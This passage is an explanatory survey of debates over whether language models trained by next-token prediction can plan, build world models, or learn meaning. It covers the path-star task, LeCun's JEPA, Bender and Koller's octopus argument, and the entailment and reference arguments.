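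Besides post-training, these systems rely on tools to check their work. They can run a program, read the error message and try again. A proof checker such as Lean can reject an invalid step before the model builds on it. Language models now produce research-level proofs that pass such checks, although a single uncorrected error would make a proof invalid.

Progress is slower where nothing can check the answer automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Faisal also cites the investor Ramez Naam, who estimates from companies' internal data that models reach 80% reliability on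 real-world tasks of only about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives durations 33 and 41 times as long. LeCun's formula is therefore a poor guide to what autoregressive models can do in principle, but they are still weak at long, unchecked work.

In his 2024 slides, LeCun granted that language models were useful for first drafts and for helping to write code, but listed reasoning, planning, mathematics and tool use among the things they did badly. The models have since improved enough at mathematics and tool use that those two criticisms are out of date.

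### A failure to learn the plan

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that a model can fail to learn accurate next-token prediction during training. They consider this a deeper problem than the one in the debate about compounding errors, which is about what happens when a model that has learned to predict accurately writes text. They attribute the training failure to teacher forcing, in which a network learning to predict the tenth token of an answer is given the correct first nine, whatever it would have written itself.

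They demonstrated the problem with a simple path-finding task. Several paths lead out from a central point without ever meeting, and the network must write out the one that ends at a given goal. Suppose one path runs 7, 12, 40, 3 and another runs 7, 25, 61, 88. The network receives the links between neighbouring points in random order, along with the start, 7, and the goal, 88. It should answer 7, 25, 61, 88. In training, this happens:

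1. To predict 25, the network has only the links, the start and the goal. It has to work backwards from 88 to 61 and from 61 to 25.
2. To predict 61, it also has the correct 25 in its input. It can simply find the link that starts with 25 and copy the other number.
3. To predict 88, it can do the same with 61.

The network soon learns to copy, after which 61 and 88 add almost nothing to the loss and only the first choice still trains it to work backwards. But learning part of the method doesn't reduce the loss on that choice, because one wrong link in the chain usually leads to the wrong first point. If the network has *C* possible operations at each of *l* steps, it may have to search through *C*^*l* combinations.

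Bachmann and Nagarajan trained networks on 200,000 such maps until they made no mistakes on the training data. On new maps of the same size and shape, the networks did no better than guessing. With five paths, they chose the right one about 20% of the time. This happened with transformers, including one already trained on ordinary text, and with Mamba, a different type of network. The networks had learned to copy links but not to plan. When the researchers supplied the first point of a randomly chosen path, the networks nearly always followed that path to its end, even if it did not lead to the goal.

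The experiments on Othello and children's stories showed that later tokens can train a network to compute useful information in advance. Later tokens don't have that effect here, because the correct earlier answers make the information unnecessary. For a similar reason, Detkov and Thomson's networks failed to combine facts when the intermediate states were visible.

The networks solve the task easily if they have to write the path backwards. From 88, each point has only one link back towards the start, so they can copy every step. The architecture can therefore represent the solution, and training can find it. A model that reasons before answering could in principle write the path backwards and then reverse it. That is still next-token prediction, but it helps only if the model has learned to write those intermediate steps.

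Another remedy is to predict several tokens at once. Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the answer in the input with meaningless placeholders, so that the networks had to predict the whole path from the map. On some of the easier maps, the networks learned the task and solved new examples. In one such case, a network learned the later points on the path first, as expected if it was working backwards from the goal. On most maps, however, this training was too hard for the networks to learn even their training examples. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) likewise describes the remedy as inconsistent, but accepts its successes as evidence that teacher forcing is to blame.

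Another remedy is to change the training text and keep the objective. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) inserts information about what comes later into the text, before the point where it is needed. Jayden Teoh and colleagues instead proposed adding to the objective in 2025. In their method, next-latent prediction, a transformer still predicts tokens but also learns to predict its own next internal state.

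It is unclear how much the flaw matters for ordinary language. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that a model trained on novels might learn to write endings that fit the preceding story without learning to plan the story around its ending. They did not test this, and ordinary text gives a model many more clues than a list of random numbers. A checking program could also make the path-finding network try again until it reached the goal. This takes few attempts for one choice among five paths, but ten such choices in a row allow nearly 10 million combinations.

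### Predicting representations instead of data

LeCun wants to change what models predict. He grants in his slides that predicting missing data works for text, where a model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A model cannot do this for every possible next frame of a video. Much of a frame is also unpredictable or unimportant, such as the exact movement of each leaf on a tree, and a network that has to predict all of it uses much of its capacity on these details.

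His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture or JEPA, predicts an abstract representation of the future instead. One encoder, a network that turns data into a list of numbers, converts what the system has observed, *x*, into a representation *s*ₓ. A second encoder converts what comes next, *y*, into *s*ᵧ. A third network, the predictor, estimates *s*ᵧ from *s*ₓ, a proposed action *a* and a variable *z* that stands for whatever the observations leave undetermined. Training reduces the distance *D* between the estimate and the real thing:

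loss = *D*(*s*ᵧ, predictor(*s*ₓ, *a*, *z*)).

Because the loss compares representations, the encoders can omit the leaves, but they can also omit everything else. If both encoders produce the same numbers for every input, the prediction is always perfect and the system has learned nothing, a failure researchers call collapse. Next-token prediction does not have this problem because the text fixes its targets.

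One way to prevent collapse is to train on mismatched pairs as well, and penalise the system for treating them as compatible. In his slides, LeCun rejects this because it works very badly when the representations have many dimensions. He favours adding terms to the loss that keep the representations informative. In a method called VICReg, one term makes each number in the representation vary across inputs, and another discourages different numbers from carrying the same information. The system must also limit the information in *z*, since otherwise *z* could contain the answer. A third method makes one encoder a slowly updated copy of the other. It works well in practice, but LeCun acknowledges that researchers do not fully understand why.

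To plan, the system encodes the current scene and proposes a sequence of actions. The predictor estimates the state after each action, and the system measures how far the final state is from the goal. It then adjusts the actions to reduce that distance before carrying any of them out. Engineers have long used this method, called model-predictive control, usually with equations they wrote themselves to describe the machine. LeCun wants the system to learn the model from observation, and eventually to plan at several levels, so that "go to Paris" is broken into steps such as "get to the airport", which is broken into smaller steps such as "find a taxi".

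Errors can still compound when a model plans this way. To look ten actions ahead, a JEPA feeds its own predictions back into the predictor, much as a language model takes its own tokens as input. It avoids errors in details that its representation leaves out, and it can observe the world again after each real action. Those observations let it check its predictions against reality, which also helps language models that run the programs they write.

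Meta reported the best-known test of this idea in June 2025. It trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video to predict representations of hidden parts of the video. Meta then used less than 62 hours of video from robot arms to train a predictor that takes actions into account. Without further training, the system controlled robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. It successfully picked up and moved unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts.

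This is good evidence that a model can learn something useful about physical actions mostly by watching. But the researchers specified the goals as images, and for picking up and placing objects they also supplied images of the intermediate stages, so people did part of the planning. The system was also sensitive to camera position, and its predictions became less accurate further ahead. The experiment supports JEPA as a way to learn about physical actions. It did not test programming or mathematics, where language models do best, so it provides little evidence about whether JEPA could replace them for other kinds of work.

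### Consequences and scenes

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, objects to the target of language-model training for another reason. In an interview with Patel in September 2025, he argued that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, not what will happen. On his view, a system learns about the world by acting in pursuit of a goal, predicting the result and correcting itself when the prediction is wrong. A language model takes no actions during pretraining, so it can't check its predictions against what happens in the world.

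Patel replied in an essay the following month that imitation and experience work together. Pretraining on human text gives a model enough ability to solve some hard problems, and reinforcement learning can then build on those successes. A system that started from nothing might never solve an olympiad problem, and so never receive a reward to learn from. This is a good defence of pretraining as a starting point, but it also partly supports Sutton's view, because further progress relies on learning from results.

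Other developers train models to generate virtual environments. In November 2025, World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, released Marble, which turns text, pictures or video into three-dimensional scenes that users can explore and edit. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates a scene frame by frame as a user moves through it. When it was announced in August 2025, it could keep a scene consistent for a few minutes.

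LeCun does not regard realistic scenes as proof of understanding. When OpenAI presented its video generator Sora in 2024, he argued that making a plausible video is very different from predicting the effects of an action. A video generator needs only one believable continuation, while planning requires predicting the result of each action under consideration. The distinction is less clear for Genie 3, which responds to the user's movements and must keep track of places that are out of view. Google DeepMind has also had a software agent pursue goals inside Genie 3's scenes. If an agent could use a skill it learned there in a real room, that would be much better evidence of a world model than a convincing picture of the room.

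## Can a model learn from text alone what words mean?

An agent in a virtual room can connect the word "door" with something it sees and opens, but during pretraining on text, a model encounters only the word. Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a model trained only on text cannot learn what "door" means, however much text it is given.

Their argument rests on a distinction between form and meaning. Form is whatever one can observe of language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language, which they write as a set of pairs:

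M ⊆ E × I.

Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and communicative intents, the things people use expressions to get across. To understand an expression is to recover the intent behind it. Someone who says "Open the window!" has a particular window in mind, and the listener works out which one from the words and the situation. Training text contains the expressions without the intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that it can't teach a model which expressions go with which intents.

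Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus that knows no English but is very good at spotting statistical patterns taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. It handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for help making a weapon, but the octopus can't offer any useful advice.

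Bender and Koller use the catapult exchange to argue that a fluent reply is poor evidence of understanding, because A supplies the meaning she finds in it. This is still a good warning. They use the bear to argue that a learner with access only to form will eventually fail when someone needs to talk about something new. That prediction looks much weaker now. When they typed A's plea into GPT-2, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!", but current chatbots give sensible advice about bears.

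But this doesn't refute the argument, which covers only systems trained purely to predict text. Bender and Koller accept that other kinds of training could teach meaning. They also say that a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, with no record of what the programs do when they run, could not learn how to execute a program. Today's coding systems can explain a great deal about what programs do, but many have also run programs and received the results.

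Bender still holds this view in 2026. She describes a language as a system of signs, each pairing a form with a meaning, and says language models receive only the forms. She also rejects the comparison with children, who learn to speak by interacting with other people. Bender and Koller cite a report that Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. In another study, toddlers learned a new word from an adult looking at the same object as they were, but not from someone speaking behind a screen.

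### What text reveals about meaning

People's reasons for writing affect what they write. Programmers, for example, often include tests that state what a piece of code should produce. A test might set *x* to 3 and then assert that *x* equals 3. A model might work out what the code means from enough of these tests. Bender and Koller grant this, but reply that the model's designers would have to give it the ability to recognise and interpret tests. They argue that this ability would already be a partial form of grounding, a connection between symbols and what they are about.

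Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked how much a perfect learner could learn from such assertions. Their learner can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, and always receives the right answer. If every expression has the same value wherever it appears, the learner can give expressions with the same value the same code. To find a code for "2+6", it goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and uses the first one with the same value, "8". It also reaches "8" first for "4+4", so both expressions get the same code.

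This method can fail when the value of an expression depends on its context. Suppose a program checks whether a number *n* is less than a hidden number M, and a learner finds that the check comes out true for every *n* up to 1,000. M could be 1,001, or it could be infinite, in which case the check means the same as "true". The learner can test larger numbers, but M could be larger still, so no finite number of tests is guaranteed to show whether M is infinite.

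Merrill and colleagues think this strengthens Bender and Koller's case, but don't claim to have proved anything about natural languages. However, a person with working senses who could run the programs but couldn't look up M would have the same problem. If *n* has an upper limit, the learner can find the answer quickly by halving the range with each question. The proof is therefore more about drawing unlimited conclusions from limited evidence than about text.

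A more hopeful result came the next year. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, studied entailment, the relation between two sentences when the truth of one guarantees the truth of the other. "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". They first imagined speakers who choose at random among all the sentences they believe. Anyone who believes *x* = "I have two cats" also believes *y* = "I have a cat", so after saying *x*, such a speaker is as likely to say *y* as to repeat *x*. If *y* is "One is orange", some people who believe *x* will not believe *y*, and the probability is lower. So *x* entails *y* exactly when

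p(*xy*) = p(*xx*),

where p(*xy*) is the probability of *x* followed by *y*.

Real people try to be informative and brief. For speakers who weigh up only these two aims, the researchers proved that *x* entails *y* exactly when

p(*xy*) / p(*x*, end) = p(*yy*) / p(*y*, end),

where "end" means that the speaker stops there. The left side compares adding *y* after *x* with stopping after *x*. The right side makes the same comparison for someone who has just said *y*. The two sides match when *y* is as redundant after *x* as it is after itself. A perfect predictor of such speakers' text would therefore contain enough information to tell which sentences entail which.

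Getting that information by counting sentences would require a lot of text. The researchers estimated that testing pairs of four-word sentences would require about 10 billion sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data. Pairs of ten-word sentences would require about 10 million times as much. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but the researchers doubted that the models of the time did this well enough for rare sentences.

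Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, then tried the test on real models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. They calculated the logarithm of the left side minus the logarithm of the right. The theory predicts a score near zero for entailment and higher scores for non-entailment. On four large collections of everyday sentence pairs, the score separated the two better than chance, but in the opposite direction, with entailed sentences scoring higher. In general, models that predicted text better also did better on this reversed test. For sentences where entailment depended on "and" or "or", the original direction worked better.

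The likely reason is that people repeat themselves much more than the theory assumes. In books, news, reviews and other writing, the researchers found that between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences were already implied by the five before them. They calculated that their idealised speakers would produce only a few such sentences per 100,000. Many of these sentences were repetitions, and many others were summaries or conclusions. One restaurant reviewer described watery oysters at length and then wrote of being "fairly disappointed in the oysters". The researchers could not explain the reversal by allowing for speakers who repeat things in case they are misheard. Allowing for conclusions that follow an explanation might account for it, but doesn't yet explain why "and" and "or" behave differently. The researchers also note that errors in the models' probabilities could have caused the reversal.

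The experiment is good evidence that models learn something about entailment by predicting text. It is weaker evidence for the 2022 theory, which predicted the wrong direction. Entailment is also a relation between sentences, so the octopus could learn that "a coconut fell" entails "something fell" and still be unable to find a coconut.

Text may also contain clues to intent. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that a model can infer properties of a text's author because doing so helps it predict the next word. For example, someone trying to sell a car will describe it differently from someone complaining about it. A model that can distinguish the two will make better predictions, even though nobody has labelled the text's purpose.

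### Does meaning require contact with things?

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a concept gets its meaning largely from its relations to other concepts, a view called conceptual role theory. They reject the assumption that a word's meaning depends on the object it picks out, since we understand "justice", which doesn't pick out any object, and "perpetual motion machine", though no such machine exists. A postage stamp is roughly something a person pays for so that a letter will be delivered, which ties its meaning to concepts such as payment and delivery. It could be made of glass or exist only online, and need not look like any stamp we have seen. When credit cards changed how people pay, we knew at once that we could buy stamps with them.

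A model can learn many such relations from text, because people's concepts shaped the text. Piantadosi and Hill say that the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, such as what one looks like, but may have other parts. They treat reference as one aspect of meaning, important for some words and not for others.

Bender and Koller had already considered a version of this reply. They object that relations among symbols leave out the main purpose of language, which is to convey intents, and that similarity between words is only "a weak reflection of actual meaning". Their objection is convincing for "coconut", since someone who could never recognise a coconut would be missing something important. It is much less convincing for "prime number", where knowing how the concept relates to others seems to be nearly all there is to know.

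Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, defend the view that language models' words can refer to things in the world. They imagine that ants crawling through sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The ants have not said anything. But when Luke, a student who had never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, reads the same sentence in a short article and texts it to a friend, he says something false about Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved it. The only substantial thing Luke believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead, yet his word still refers to Peano because he got it from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

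Mandelkern and Linzen's argument draws on the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. Putnam pointed out that many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but are still wrong when they call an elm a "beech". The word refers to whatever their community, especially its experts, uses it for. A language model also gets its words from people who used them to talk about things. If it counts as a member of their linguistic community, its words may refer too. Mandelkern and Linzen find the usual reasons for excluding it unconvincing, but they don't claim to have settled the matter.

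Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reject this conclusion in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, which language models can't plausibly have. Luke's case shows that a speaker can refer to Peano without having an accurate description of him in mind. But Luke presumably intends to use the name as other people do, and it is unclear whether a model has any such intention.

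A model's text might have meaning even if the model hasn't learned what words mean, because the text could inherit its meaning from human writing, as a photocopy does from its original. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) defend the idea that even new sentences can inherit meaning this way. They also raise a difficulty for this view, which is that models sometimes refer to new things. If a model invents a name for something that nobody has named before, the name can't get its reference from earlier human use.

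Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model's words refer, while Bender and Koller ask whether a model can learn what words refer to, so their arguments conflict less directly than they seem to. The word "Peano" in a model's output could refer to Peano even if the model had learned nothing about him. That would make the output meaningful, but we could infer little from it about what the model understands.

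### How much knowledge can language hold?

Unlike Bender, the philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun grant in their 2022 essay *AI and the limits of language* that predicting words gives a model "some genuine understanding", including the ability to explain jokes and solve word problems. They argue that the limit is language itself, which leaves out most of what people know. A musical score and a recording hold different information about a piece, and neither gives anyone the skill to play it. Language is good at describing separate objects and their relations, but bad at conveying an irregular shape or the movements needed to surf a wave. People can communicate in so few words because they already share an understanding of the world that they got by living in it.

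They conclude that a system trained only on language will never approximate human intelligence, even if training continues until "the heat death of the universe". Some of their evidence is out of date. They wrote that models could remember roughly a paragraph and could explain long division without being able to do it. Models now write long programs and prove theorems. But people can write down almost everything about mathematics and programming, so success there doesn't answer the point about surfing.

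Browning has since focused on what he calls comprehension, rather than competence with words. In The AITEC Podcast's *Unmasking the Fake Minds of Large Language Models*, he describes asking a model how to get a couch onto a roof without stairs or a pulley. It suggested inflating the couch, or lowering it from a truck bed. These answers make sense as word associations, since inflated things float, but not as physics. Browning adds requirements from Immanuel Kant, such as a grasp of a world that can prove one's beliefs wrong and a lasting self that takes responsibility for them.

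The couch example comes from a 2022 paper, so it is weak evidence about current models. More recent research suggests that models know something about what can happen. *Do AI language models 'understand' the real world?* (Brown University, 2026) reports that language models distinguish internally between commonplace, improbable, impossible and nonsensical events. This does not show that a model can plan how to move a couch, but it does involve a kind of knowledge that Browning says models handle badly.

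LeCun has not softened his view. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports him saying in April that systems that manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart". In 2024 he supported the argument with a calculation. A large language model had trained on about 10 trillion tokens, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with some 2 million optic nerve fibres each carrying about 10 bytes a second:

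16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 × 10 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes.

That is more than 50 times as much data as the model received. But bytes are a poor measure of knowledge. Most of what a child sees is nearly identical to what they saw a moment earlier, while a sentence may sum up years of someone's experience. LeCun replies that repetition is useful, because a system learns the structure of the world from what stays the same. Children born blind get none of this visual data but still learn to talk and get around. They have touch, hearing and movement, so the comparison supports the importance of experience in general more than that of sight.

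### Do text and images lead to the same place?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models improve, their internal representations become more alike, whatever kind of data they learn from, because all the data comes from the same world. If language left out nearly everything we learn by seeing, we would instead expect models trained on text to represent the world very differently from models trained on images. The hypothesis is close to Ilya Sutskever's idea that text is a projection of reality.

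Huh and colleagues tested this by giving captions to language models and the matching pictures to vision models. For each picture and its caption, they checked whether the two models represented the same other items as most similar to it. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it agreed with the vision models. But even the highest agreement was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they left open whether the gap between that score and 1 was noise or a real difference. The captions were written by people who could see the pictures, so the result shows that some of the structure of what people see survives in what they write. It does not show that a language model could recognise any of the things they see.

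Research on colour gives a more direct idea of what a model trained only on text is missing. Piantadosi and Hill cite a 2021 finding that such a model had recovered much of the geometry of colours, such as which ones are close together. In related work, language models needed only a few examples linking words to real things to match the remaining words correctly. Bender and Koller could accept this, since they agree that text combined with grounding can teach meaning. But if a few examples are enough, the model must have learned most of what it needed from text, at least for colours.

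Piantadosi and Hill report that models trained on both pictures and text match people's judgements about words better than models trained on text alone. But in 2022, even those models couldn't simulate how their own actions would change their surroundings. A still picture doesn't show what happens to an object when someone pushes it. LeCun's JEPA design is meant to learn this from video and robot actions.

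Browning and LeCun also need to explain why language has worked so well as training data if it records so little. *How important is language for human like intelligence* (2026) asks whether it is a coincidence that AI's wide-ranging abilities came from training on language, or whether language is special. Comparing networks trained on language with networks trained only on other kinds of data would be the most direct test. Language may be special because writers have already picked out the objects, causes and motives that matter to people, whereas a network trained on video has to find them itself.

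### What researchers believe

A 2022 survey asked researchers in natural language processing whether some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes the answers as split almost evenly. Of the 480 respondents, 51% agreed. The share rose to 67% for models that also learn from other kinds of data, such as images. About a third doubted that even adding such data would be enough. The survey took place several months before the release of ChatGPT, and it left respondents to decide what counted as non-trivial.
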